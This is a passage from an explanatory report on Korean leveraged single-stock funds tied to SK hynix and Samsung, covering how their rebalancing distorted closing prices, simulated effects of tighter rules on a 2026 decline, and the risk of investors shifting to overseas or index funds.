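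A limit based on what the auction can absorb has another problem if regulators set it for each stock separately. Woo (2026), in *The Loop-Gain Matrix*, found signs that rebalancing by the SK hynix funds also moved Samsung's closing price, and estimates that these funds accounted for about 41% of the variation in Samsung's temporary closing-price distortions. A regulator who looked only at the Samsung funds would therefore underestimate the pressure on Samsung's shares.

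Better rules would not have prevented most of the decline that followed. SK hynix fell 50.1% from peak to trough in July, and it still fell 43.5% to 49.2% in Zhao's simulation without the feedback. The simulations also assume that the rules would not change the news or market depth, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking of the rules.

### Sending investors abroad

AMRO warns that very strict rules could push investors towards less regulated funds overseas, which Korea was trying to prevent when it approved its own funds. The authorities anticipated this and applied the deposit rule to foreign single-stock funds too. Analysts cited in Financial News' *Regulators to Extend Overseas ETF Rules to Curb Capital Outflows* (2026) doubted that this would bring much of the money back to Korea.

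Korea's rule cannot apply to foreign investors in the Hong Kong funds, which were more than twice as large as the Korean ones before the crash. If Korean investors found a way to move their money there, the pressure on SK hynix shares would hardly change, because the banks behind those funds trade the shares in Seoul.

By late August, some of the money seemed to be going elsewhere, with Financial News reporting that individuals were buying leveraged funds on the KOSDAQ 150 and Nasdaq-100. These buyers were still taking a large risk, and those who chose the Nasdaq fund were still sending money abroad. But an index fund spreads its rebalancing over many companies, so this shift would reduce the pressure on Samsung Electronics and SK hynix shares even if Koreans borrowed and gambled as much as before.
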